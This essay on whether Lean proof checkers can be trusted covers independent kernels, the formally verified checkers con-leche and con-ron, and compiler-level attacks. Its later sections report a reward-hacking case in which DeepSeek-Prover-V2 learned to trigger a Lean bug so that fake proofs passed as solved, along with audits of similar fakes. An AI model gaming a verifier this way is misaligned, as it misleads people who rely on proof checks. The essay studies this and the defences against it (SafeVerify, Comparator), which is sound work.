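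An attacker can fool both checkers without finding a fault they share. The Collatz proof combined two unrelated faults, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the kernel's bug was suited to such combinations. Multiplying the checkers' failure rates doesn't measure this risk, because the attacker needs each checker to have some exploitable fault at the same time, and a way to fit the exploits into one proof. Both checkers had such faults in the summer of 2026.

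Not every pair of bugs will combine so easily, and each extra checker gives the attacker more work. A recipient can also use a checker that the attacker doesn't know about. The attacker can't change a proof after submitting it, but the recipient can keep the exported file and check it again whenever someone repairs or improves a checker. Even so, the recipient must still assume that no single invalid proof passes every checker used. The Lean Language Reference lists a bug that affects all of the checkers as one of the risks that remain even after its most thorough procedure.

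### Forks, ports and AI-written checkers

Some of the Arena's 36 entries share code, so they are not 36 independent checkers. Two are versions of the official kernel. Kefir and kefir-wasm come from the same version of the same source code, and so do metalean-slow and metalean-fast. A fork starts as a copy of another program's code, so it has that program's bugs until someone fixes them. Kiota's developers describe it as "Not a nanoda fork", evidently because they expected people to wonder whether it was one.

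How much a related checker adds depends on where the fault is. A step-by-step translation into another language keeps any mistake in the algorithm, but it can expose faults in the original compiler or runtime because it uses different ones. That was the purpose of con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche. A new algorithm on the old runtime can expose mistakes in the original algorithm, but it keeps any fault in the runtime. Nanoda uses a different algorithm, compiler and runtime from the official kernel, but its author still had to work from the same understanding of Lean's rules.

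One Arena test gives a small example of the pattern that Knight and Leveson found. Six entries, written in five languages (Rust, Fortran, C++, Lean and Vow), accept an invalid proof called `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, so using different languages did not prevent the shared error. The six entries represent perhaps four separately developed programs, because two are the metalean pair and two others, nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, are probably related.

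The jump from five entries to 36 in nine months is hard to explain without AI. Claude wrote con-leche, for example, under close human supervision. AI makes a second checker easier to write, but it could also make checkers more alike. A language model was probably trained on the source code of both the official kernel and nanoda, and if it gets a rule wrong, it may repeat the error in every checker it writes. Someone who wants AI-written checkers to be independent would do better to use different models, give them a description of the logic without any existing code, and see whether the resulting checkers fail on different tests.

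### Fifty million lines

A second checker has to check the whole proof, and proofs are growing quickly. In October 2026 de Moura put Mathlib at 2.5 million lines and Tau Ceti, another mathematics library, at over 3 million. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and a repository for one result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million. People in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

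The Arena's figures for Mathlib give a rough idea of what this means. Its exported file takes up 5.9 GB, and the official kernel uses 9.9 GB of memory to check it. If size and effort grow in proportion to the number of lines, a project of 50 million lines needs 20 times as much:

| | Mathlib | 50 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Exported file | 5.9 GB | About 120 GB |
| Official kernel, memory | 9.9 GB | About 200 GB |
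| Official kernel, time | 33.7 minutes | About 11 hours |
| nano-lean, memory | 5.0 GB | About 100 GB |
| nano-lean, time | 63 seconds | About 21 minutes |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, because AI-written proofs may well need more or less work per line than Mathlib. They suggest that faster checkers can greatly reduce the checking time, but that memory is harder to deal with, since few people own a computer with 100 GB of it. A billion lines would take 20 times as much.

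De Moura says that the current approach to external checking does not scale to developments of this size. His team is working on a binary export format, which should be much more compact than JSON text, and on incremental checking, in which an external checker processes only what has changed since the last run. At present, changing one lemma in a large library means exporting and checking everything again.

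Incremental checking would add the record of which parts the checker has already accepted to the trusted base. The checker relies on this record when it skips unchanged parts, so an attacker who can alter the record can get a false lemma into the library without any bug in the checker. Similarly, Lean4checker already lets users check only some modules and assume that the others are correct, which is faster than replaying everything with the `--fresh` option.

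## Can a checker itself be proved correct?

An extra checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults, and no amount of testing can guarantee that. Carneiro's third defense, formal verification, is to prove a theorem about the checker's code that rules out whole classes of faults, including ones nobody has thought of. Since October 2026 Lean has come with two checkers that have such a proof, con-leche and con-ron, and in November people ran both on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

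### What the theorem states

As de Moura describes it, con-leche's theorem is that every environment the program accepts has a model in set theory. The model follows one that Carneiro constructed in a 2019 thesis. Each type stands for a set, and each term of that type for a member of the set. Lean's natural numbers stand for a copy of the ordinary ones. Expressions that the kernel treats as equal stand for the same thing.

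In such a model, False stands for the empty set, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Every theorem con-leche accepts must also be true in the model. This rules out the case where a faulty checker accepts a disproof of a true conjecture but, because of a second fault, fails on the short step from there to False.

However, the theorem applies only to the files con-leche accepts. A program that rejected every file would also satisfy it, so people still have to run con-leche on real proofs to find out whether it is useful.

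### Carneiro's model and its large cardinals

Most of the model is ordinary set theory, but it needs inaccessible cardinals to represent Lean's universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. `Nat` belongs to the universe `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on without end. Each universe contains every function type that users can build from its members, so the set that represents it must be large enough to contain them all. Inaccessible cardinals supply such sets.

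Carneiro states the exact result as consistency with respect to ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, for every whole number n. Each proof needs only finitely many of these cardinals, because it can mention only finitely many universes. In a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute recalled that Mathlib never uses more than about four universe levels.

The thesis was a proof on paper, and one of its technical lemmas contains an error. Carneiro has therefore downgraded some of its theorems to conjectures, including the one that an expression's type is unique. The consistency result still holds, because the model can be constructed without the lemma. Lean 4 later added nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures, which the thesis did not cover. These problems are good reasons to have a machine check such proofs and to recheck them whenever the logic changes.

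### Why the proof has to assume something

Suppose Lean could prove, with no extra assumption, that a checker for Lean's whole logic never accepts a proof of False. The checker would accept any proof of False that the logic allowed, so Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the proof would show that Lean is inconsistent.

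A proof can get around the limit by assuming more or by proving less about the checker. John Harrison did both for HOL Light in 2006. He used HOL Light to prove its usual logic consistent after adding an axiom that asserts a larger infinite set. He also proved, without the added axiom, the consistency of a weaker logic that lacks the axiom of infinity.

Con-leche's proof assumes more, namely that the set theory behind the model is consistent. In principle, Lean could also escape the limit by verifying a checker that allows only the four or so universe levels used in Mathlib, because Lean with more levels can build a model of Lean with fewer. But such a proof wouldn't help anyone who doubts the levels themselves, since it would use more of them than the checker allows.

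The assumption is much safer to trust than several thousand lines of C++. Mathematicians have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction. Finding one would be a mathematical discovery, which an attacker is unlikely to make by probing a program.

### How con-leche came about

In July 2026, new kernel bugs were turning up and lean4lean's proof was unfinished. Breitner, who was on leave from the organization that develops Lean, first tried something less ambitious than a verified checker. On July 30 he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a "verifying" checker, which would justify each of its steps while it ran.

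The program started as a fork of nanoda and included a small LCF-style core for proofs in set theory. It had to prove that each simplified expression stood for the same set as the original, and that each term's set was a member of the set for its inferred type. If a run finished, that Lean proof was valid, even if parts of the checker outside the core had bugs.

Within a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Building and passing around the set-theoretic statements took a lot of work. Function calls added more, because to replace `(fun x => b) a` by b with a in place of x, the program had to prove that a lies in the function's domain. An ordinary type checker can rely on Lean's typing rules for this, but the program could not use them in a proof about sets, so it had to work out the types again each time. Breitner called such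 extra work the "certification tax."

He abandoned the program but kept a by-product, a tool that rebuilds any Lean inductive type from a few very basic ones and proves the rules for computing with it as ordinary Lean theorems. Paulson had found this kind of derivation lacking in Lean, and the tool supplies it, although outside the kernel.

A verified checker doesn't need to produce proofs as it runs, because someone has already proved one theorem about its code. One such checker, con-leche, is written in Lean, so theorems about it can also be stated in Lean. Claude, in its Fable and Opus versions, wrote both con-leche and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads.

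The proof must be updated as Lean's kernel changes. Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof. Repairing the proof should expose any change that introduces a new soundness bug.

### Con-ron

Con-leche's theorem is about its Lean source code, so it doesn't rule out faults in Lean's compiler or runtime. Con-ron, the Rust translation of con-leche, is meant to guard against those.

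Breitner made the translation with AI and then proved that it refines con-leche's algorithm. Here, this means that con-ron accepts a proof only if con-leche's algorithm would accept it too, so con-leche's theorem also holds for con-ron. The proof relies on Aeneas, which Lean's website describes as a toolchain that translates Rust programs into the languages of several proof assistants. Aeneas turns each Rust function into a mathematical function in Lean, where one can prove theorems about it as about any other function.

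De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the Rust compiler has the same bug as Lean's compiler or runtime, so he recommends running both checkers. Con-ron adds little protection against a mistake in con-leche's proof or its assumptions, because con-ron's guarantee depends on them. Con-ron also adds Aeneas to the trusted base, because if Aeneas translates the program wrongly, the theorem is about a different program.

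### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Lean library of 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) logs the checks that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran that day with an AI coding tool. The exported proof was a 61.6 GB file. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80 threads. The official kernel had replayed all the compiled modules but was still checking the exported file when Sutherland last updated the log that evening.

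A newer version of con-leche than the one bundled with Lean 4.36 accepted the proof. The proof used a reflexive inductive type, in which a constructor takes a function that returns members of the type. The bundled versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support this, so both declined the proof. That is consistent with the theorem about them, which allows a checker to decline any proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It listed con-leche and con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof and noted that both come with a formal proof "relative to set theory." Con-leche, run in a comparison mode, also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was the same as the statement in Mathlib.

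### What con-leche's theorem leaves out

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), a paper about the Riemann proof, separates the soundness of the checking process from the derivability of the statement and its faithfulness to the intended claim. Con-leche's theorem is mainly about soundness. It rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, such as a forgotten test for phantom arguments. It also covers flaws in the logic, because con-leche could not accept an environment in which Lean's rules had led to a contradiction. It doesn't establish that a formal statement means what people think it means, or that the compiler, runtime and processor work correctly.

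The theorem also doesn't guarantee derivability, because con-leche could accept a term that Lean's official rules would reject, provided that the resulting environment still had a model. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but the theorem isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether con-leche implements Lean's logic exactly.

The model also affects which axioms con-leche can accept. The official kernel accepts `axiom unsound : False` as a well-formed declaration. An environment with that axiom has no model, so con-leche must reject the axiom for the theorem to hold.

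### What lean4lean proves

Carneiro has a different goal in lean4lean, the older project. He is formalizing Lean's typing rules in Lean and proving that the checker's functions follow them. For example, if the function that compares two expressions returns "equal," that equality must be derivable from the rules. A separate proof would show that the rules are consistent, assuming the large cardinals. With both parts in place, lean4lean's acceptance of a statement would mean that it is derivable by Lean's own rules, which would answer Pollack's question "Is it a theorem?"

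This matters for the official kernel too, because lean4lean's code follows it closely. A mistake that prevents a proof about one of them is probably present in the other. Carneiro has already found a soundness bug this way:

1. To simplify `(fun x => b) a`, the kernel has a shortcut. If b doesn't mention x, the answer is just b.
2. To test this quickly, Lean stores a 20-bit number with every expression, from which the kernel can tell whether any variables still refer to something outside it. Zero means that none do.
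3. Carneiro had to prove that this number is always right. He couldn't, because it can overflow in a sufficiently deep expression.
4. Lean did test for overflow, but after reporting the error, the program carried on with a default value of 0, so the kernel took an expression with variables to have none.
5. A similar fault affected universe levels. By nesting a harmless operation about 17 million times, one could make Lean treat two different universes as equal.

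Carneiro says this bug was found "entirely theoretically," by failing to prove a theorem and working backward to an exploit. Testing was unlikely to find it because nobody writes such expressions.

Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash on overflow. This protects users but leaves a gap in lean4lean's proof, because Lean's logic doesn't take the crash into account. In the logic, the stored number can never exceed 20 bits, but the true value can. Carneiro's proof therefore still relied on an assumption about this number that he called unsound, although no running program could reach a counterexample.

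In the published version, he had verified the main functions for checking types and comparing expressions, but not inductive types, projections or the function that adds declarations to the environment. The phantom-argument bug was in the unverified part, and de Moura wrote that trying to finish verifying that part would have exposed it. In October he expected the whole proof within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumors that an AI had finished the theory, but nobody had published it.

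### MetaRocq and Candle

MetaRocq is a type checker for Rocq, written and verified in Rocq. Its developers have proved more about its algorithm than Carneiro has about lean4lean's. They have shown that it accepts only well-typed terms and that it is complete, meaning it accepts every well-typed term. Nobody can prove completeness for Lean's kernel, because it sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. The work has also exposed a bug in Rocq.

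Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, MetaRocq has to assume that calculation in Rocq's logic always terminates. It also takes the properties of Rocq's guard checker as axioms. Leaving the guard checker unverified is a serious omission in practice, because many of Rocq's recent bugs were there, and MetaRocq's theorem wouldn't have ruled them out. According to Carneiro, MetaRocq also can't yet check Rocq's standard library, because it doesn't support some features of the logic. Carneiro developed Lean4lean in the opposite order, first making it work on all of Mathlib and then beginning the proofs.

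Candle, which Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell presented in 2022, has the correctness proof that extends closest to the hardware. It is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has been proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program should. Together with a proof that Candle's kernel follows the rules of higher-order logic and that those rules are sound, this gives a single theorem that everything the machine code produces as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic.

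The guarantee extends to programs that users write while Candle is running, since Candle compiles them with the same verified compiler. This closes the loophole in the LCF architecture that `Obj.magic` opens in OCaml. HOL Light's simple logic and small kernel made Candle easier to verify. Candle can't check Lean proofs, though.

| Checker | Logic | Algorithm | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche | Proved to have a model, assuming the set theory is consistent | Proved | Trusts Lean's compiler and runtime |
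| con-ron | Inherits con-leche's result | Proved to refine con-leche's | Trusts Aeneas and the Rust compiler |
| lean4lean, as published | Formalized in part; consistency proof still to come | Proved for the main functions, without inductive types | Trusts Lean's compiler and runtime |
| MetaRocq | Assumes that calculation terminates | Proved, except for the guard checker | Verified for one early stage of compilation; trusts the rest |
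| Candle | Proved sound, assuming a suitable set theory | Proved | Proved, for a mathematical description of the processor |

### Who checks the checker?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who attacked program verification with Alan Perlis in 1979, returned to the subject after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that formal verification does not stop the regress of doubt, because believing a proof that Lean has accepted requires trusting the kernel, the C++ compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They conclude that the proof is just "a dogmatic assertion wrapped in a compiler script" if people can't trace and verify every link in that chain.

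They support this with an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984. An attacker changes a compiler so that it recognizes the program that checks passwords at login and secretly adds a master password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes into any new copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one still contains the attack.

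The same trick would work on a proof checker. A corrupted compiler could recognize con-leche's source code and compile it into a program that accepts one particular false theorem. The source code would still be correct and the proof about it valid, but that proof would not apply to the compiled program that people ran.

The objection is right about the kernel, compiler and operating system, but DeMillo and Lipton also include the language model that found the proof and the step that turned its output into Lean, which don't need to be trusted. If either goes wrong, the kernel should reject the proof, or the proof is of the wrong theorem, which a reader can see from the statement. They also attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the two programs had different bugs.

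One reply to Thompson is to use more than one compiler, a method David Wheeler worked out in detail as "diverse double-compiling." An unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program compiles the same source again. If the original compiler contains no hidden change and always produces the same output from the same input, the final program should match it bit for bit. A hidden change would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching attack.

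A looser version of this idea is to compare the verdicts of con-leche and con-ron instead of comparing machine code. The two checkers are not completely separate. Lean's compiler produces C code, which Lean normally compiles with Clang, and both Clang and the Rust compiler use LLVM to generate machine code. A fault in LLVM could therefore affect both checkers. Someone worried about this could build one of them with tools that don't use LLVM.

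Verified compilation is a stronger reply because it rules out both accidental faults and Thompson's attack in the machine code that the theorem covers. CakeML's developers ran the compiler on itself inside a proof assistant, HOL4, so that no ordinary compiler had to produce the verified one. But HOL4 itself depends on a compiler and a processor, so doubt about it remains. Lean has nothing close to this. Böving said in 2025 that Lean's developers didn't want a verified compiler, although de Moura now wants to verify parts of the compiler.

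For the Riemann proof, people mostly relied on having many different checks. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, by the day after its release dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file, and checkers written in several programming languages had accepted it. An attack like Thompson's could explain this only if someone had corrupted several compilers in advance, each in a way that made a different checker accept the same false theorem. The attacker would also have had to prepare for con-leche, which was at most a few months old. An accidental explanation is no more plausible, since each program would need a fault that turned this rejection into an acceptance but left its other results unchanged.

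None of this ends the regress, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that "absolute correctness," the phrase Lean's home page used, is too strong a claim. But their conclusion doesn't follow, because a doubter can test a machine-checked proof, unlike a dogmatic assertion. Someone who suspects a particular compiler or processor can run the check again without it.

### Is con-leche's proof circular?

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This seems circular, because people wanted con-leche after finding bugs in that kernel. If the kernel has a soundness bug and the proof relies on it, the correctness theorem may be false.

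This circularity is less serious than it looks, because the official kernel needs to be right only about this one proof. If it is, con-leche's guarantee applies to every proof it later checks, including proofs that exploit bugs in the official kernel. People can also examine one proof much more thoroughly than millions. They can export it, run nanoda and other checkers on it, and check it again after each kernel repair. Having con-leche check its own proof would add little, since a faulty con-leche might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

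Claude wrote the proof, so nobody should rely on the author's good intentions. Nobody needs to if several checkers accept the proof and people read the theorem's statement, including the definition of a model and the assumption about set theory. No checker would detect a mistake in that statement, so it would be worse than a mistake in the proof.

The circularity is a bigger problem for someone who doubts Lean's logic and not just its code. If the logic were inconsistent, Lean could prove anything, including that con-leche is correct. Con-leche's theorem therefore can't by itself reassure this person, even though the communities' statement on the Riemann proof offers it as an answer to worries about the logic. It still helps somewhat, because someone who suspects nested inductive types, for instance, could check whether con-leche's proof depends on them. If it doesn't, a contradiction that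 arises only from those types would not undermine the proof.

A proof in a different logic would answer the doubt more directly. Bresolin and Mamino point out that formalizing Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, would give a Lean kernel verified outside Lean. It would also let people translate Lean proofs about whole numbers into set-theoretic proofs that Isabelle could check. They call this nontrivial and leave open whether it would be practical. Until someone does it, a person who rejects Lean's logic can read Carneiro's argument on paper, but would have to work around the faulty lemma and extend the argument to Lean 4.

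## What changes when the prover is an AI trained to be accepted?

Someone who writes proofs by hand can use a faulty checker for years without noticing, because soundness bugs tend to involve constructions that ordinary mathematics doesn't use. This is less reassuring for a learned prover (an AI system that writes formal proofs) if its developers trained it by rewarding accepted proofs, because that training makes any kind of accepted output more common, whether or not it is a real proof.

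DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the company DeepSeek released in April 2025, is a typical example. Each round of reinforcement learning used 256 problems, and the model wrote 32 attempts at each (Ren, Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025). An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. The training then made the rewarded attempts more likely relative to the other attempts at the same problem. In another stage, called expert iteration, the developers trained each new version on accepted proofs of problems that earlier versions had failed to solve.

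Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, but one of the 32 attempts happens to trigger a bug in the checking software. Only that attempt earns a reward, so training reinforces it. Expert iteration can make this worse because it concentrates on unsolved problems, where real proofs are rarest and so fakes can make up a larger share of accepted proofs.

A model can learn to exploit a bug in Lean without planning to deceive anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking. Jason Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, describes how a model could find a bug by randomly trying millions of things in Lean, then learn to repeat whatever works.

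### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

Ren and colleagues tested a large version of the model, with 671 billion parameters, and a small one with 7 billion. The large one solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate competition. The small one solved 13 that the large one hadn't. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper noted that the small model often used lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and suggested that this technique helped with certain problems. The appendix included two of these proofs.

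Lean users began discussing the results in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on April 30 (Jiang, 2025). The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that the two proofs under discussion both used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. This tactic searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, the tactic fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean should then warn that the theorem uses it.

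DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9, and there the warning didn't appear. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) traced the reason:

1. The tactic marked its placeholder as standing in for an error that Lean had already reported, although Lean hadn't reported one.
2. The cardinal lemmas introduced a universe level that the theorem's statement didn't mention. This is an error, and it made Lean stop processing the theorem.
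3. Lean hides errors that involve a placeholder of this kind, since they usually just follow from an earlier error. It therefore hid this one too.
4. Because Lean had stopped, it never reached the step that prints the `sorry` warning. It also never sent the proof to the kernel or added the theorem to the environment.

Each resulting file produced no errors and no warning about `sorry`. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that version's checking program relied on such messages and that the new version probably used the same program. The program would have counted each file as a solved problem.

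Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a user interface bug, not a soundness bug. Nobody could use the supposed theorem to prove anything else, because it didn't exist. Lean 4.13 fixed the bug, apparently as a side effect of other changes, and developers fixed a related one for version 4.20 after Zhu reported it.

In at least one of the printed proofs, the model's "skill" with cardinal numbers was therefore a way of triggering the error that hid the gap. Zhu first thought the model used these lemmas by coincidence, but changed his mind after isolating the bug. Xin also hadn't seen `apply?` in any proof from the previous version, which fits the idea that the new training had reinforced it.

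### What the corrections changed

Lean users identified three affected proofs within days. Two were the ones in the appendix, and the third was in miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems. Several people used different tools to recheck the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had published, and found that only the one with `apply?` was bad.

InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who relayed a suggestion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". The suggestion was right about the two proofs in the appendix but wrong about the 49 behind the main result. All 49 passed when George Tsoukalas, who verifies entries for the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked them in June with the tool SafeVerify. He also found that two of the formal statements had mistakes that made the problems too easy, so the score fell to 47.

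When DeepSeek revised its paper that summer, it acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and said that the large model's outputs didn't show this behavior. But it also removed the bad miniF2F proof from its published solutions and lowered one of the large model's scores from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, took these changes as evidence that the large model had used the bug too.

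The main results barely changed, but finding the problem took some luck. Readers noticed it because DeepSeek had printed two of the bad proofs and presented them as interesting.

### Placeholder proofs in 2026

The small model kept the habit after Lean's developers had fixed the original bug. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested it on PutnamBench along with two other learned provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover. They compared independent attempts with a tree search, which uses the checker's verdicts to decide which proof plans to develop further. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled, to find any that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. These are the results for DeepSeek's small model:

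| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted at first | Depended on `sorryAx` | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Making four times as many independent attempts produced one more real proof and four more fakes. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but fakes made up between 31% and 44% of the accepted proofs in every row.

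Vamshi and Yang attribute the fakes to the bug from 2025. But they used Lean 4.15, where the warning about `sorry` should normally have appeared. They describe their first check as a scan of the source text for the word `sorry`, so it may have missed these proofs simply because a proof that uses `apply?` doesn't contain that word.

The audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover or Kimina-Prover, and none from DeepSeek's model on the other three benchmarks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". That is a sensible assumption when designing a checker, but it overstates what has happened so far. A model has to produce an exploit during training before the reward can reinforce it, and some models apparently never do.

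### Do AI agents exploit Lean unasked?

Breitner wrote on December 3, 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He called the concern theoretical and said he had only seen "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. A year earlier, Rute had said in the Zulip Chat Archive that it had been "rare so far" for AI systems to exploit Lean's quirks.

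Breitner's remark conflicts with the DeepSeek case only if it covers every AI system and every kind of bug. He was discussing whether an agent asked for a proof might decide to look for a kernel bug instead. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote out proofs, and there is no sign that it intended to cheat. The exploit emerged through trial and error during training, and the bug was in Lean's error messages, not its kernel. But the case does show that rewarding acceptance can produce an exploit nobody asked for.

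Breitner is well placed to notice such attempts, but his evidence covers only those that somebody detected. Agents can exploit kernel bugs when asked, as OpenAI's did after Selsam reported the equality bug. Unrequested attacks on the kernel seem rare at present, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate how rare.

### How much does acceptance show?

The number matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a prover works on a statement that is true with probability p, judging by everything known beforehand. If the statement is true, the prover finds a real proof with chance 0.2. Whenever it has no real proof, it produces a fake that the checker accepts with chance e. If the statement is false, only a fake can be accepted. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an accepted statement is true:

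```
P(true | accepted) = p(0.2 + 0.8e) / [p(0.2 + 0.8e) + (1 − p)e]
```

| Probability beforehand | e = 0.000001 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999995 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 0.17 |

Counting statements makes the bottom right figure easier to understand. Of 1,000 surprising statements, 10 are true and 990 are false. The prover finds real proofs of about two of the true ones, and the checker accepts fake proofs of about ten of the false ones. So only about two of the roughly 12 accepted statements are true.

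The calculation assumes that the formal statement means what people think it means and that the logic cannot prove false statements. It also assumes that a fake proof is as likely for a false statement as for a true one without a real proof. This last assumption is reasonable for a soundness bug, which can be used to prove anything, but other exploits may work only on certain statements.

Both chances cover all of the prover's attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an accepted fake, 1,000 attempts have a chance of about 0.001. For a statement with a prior probability of 0.01, this lowers the result from 0.9995 to 0.67, if the overall chance of a real proof is still 0.2. Once training has reinforced an exploit that works on any statement, the chance of a fake, e, may also jump to nearly 1 for every problem the prover fails to solve.

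A value of 0.01 is realistic for a weak checking program. In Vamshi and Yang's run with 128 independent attempts, the model produced fake proofs that the program accepted for 8 of the 649 problems without a real proof, or 1.2%. The model's chance of finding a real proof was about 1.5%. If fakes were equally common for false statements, acceptance by that program would only roughly double the odds that a statement was true.

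A surprising theorem needs stronger checks than an expected one. Reaching 0.99 confidence in a statement whose initial probability was 0.01 requires the chance of an accepted fake proof to be about 1 in 50,000 or less. Hardly anyone expected a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so when Lean accepted Kumar's, a bug was a much more likely explanation than a real disproof.

When a theorem is already expected to be true, acceptance can leave more doubt about the proof than about the theorem. If a statement has a 0.99 probability of being true beforehand and e is 0.01, acceptance raises that probability to 0.9995, but the probability that the proof is real is only 0.96. DeepSeek's bad miniF2F proof is an example. The theorem is true by a standard inequality between averages, so nobody could have detected the fake by looking for a false conclusion.

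### From a clean build to a judge

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the AI's motives. The manual describes four levels, each of which adds to the protection of the ones before:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
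| A build without errors or warnings, or the blue check marks | Catches gaps in the current theorem and honest bugs in tactics | Imported libraries have no gaps or bad axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Finds gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the theorem's dependencies | The authors of the code and libraries are honest |
| `lean4checker --fresh` | Replays stored proofs through the kernel, which exposes theorems that bypassed it | The compiled files are well formed, and no code has changed the statement's meaning or compromised the computer |
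| Comparator with `--paranoid` | Fixes the statement in advance, isolates the author's code, and runs several kernels | The fixed statement, the sandbox, Comparator itself and Lean's logic are sound, and no fake gets past every kernel |

The DeepSeek case shows why stronger levels of checking should be used in addition to weaker ones, not instead of them. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) describes what each check would have done. Building the proofs gave no errors. Running lean4checker, generally the stronger tool, wouldn't have helped, because it rechecks the theorems in a file without checking whether the expected theorem is there. The weaker `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem, but only because it gives an error when run on a theorem that doesn't exist.

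The missing tool was a judge, which compares a submission with a fixed statement and a list of permitted axioms before having the proof checked. Two people had already written one. Rob Lewis had made an autograder for students' Lean homework, and when he and Morrison tried it on an example of the DeepSeek bug, it reported "Declaration not found in submission".

The other judge was SafeVerify, which GasStationManager had adapted mostly from lean4checker. According to its entry in Lean's package index (Reservoir, *SafeVerify*), it takes two compiled files, one containing the required theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and the other containing the submission. It replays both through the kernel, checks that every required theorem and definition is present and unchanged, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. In the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* discussion, someone posted a "proof" that the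 square root of 2 is 2, which relied on redefining the square root notation. SafeVerify rejected it because the theorem no longer matched the required one.

SafeVerify leaves some precautions to the user. It doesn't replay imported files, and it advises users to compile submissions in a sandbox, since Lean code can run other programs and alter files while it compiles. Rute argued in May 2025 that Lean needed an official judge, and that its developers should treat any wrong acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug.

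### How Comparator works

Lean's developers built Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve olympiad-style mathematics problems. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, sets out the procedure:

1. The recipient writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` as its proof. A settings file lists the theorem's name and the axioms that a proof may use.
2. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result with lean4export.
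3. It does the same with the submitted solution. The sandbox lets the author's code read files but write to hardly anything outside the project's build folder.
4. It compares the two exports. The theorem must be the same in both, and so must every definition that its statement uses, directly or indirectly.
5. It traces the axioms behind the submitted proof and rejects any that aren't on the list.
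6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has asked for them, other kernels.

The author's code runs only in step 3, and the later steps use only the exported data. Unlike lean4checker and SafeVerify, Comparator also avoids loading compiled Lean files. Lean copies these files straight into memory, so a deliberately malformed one could compromise the program that loads it.

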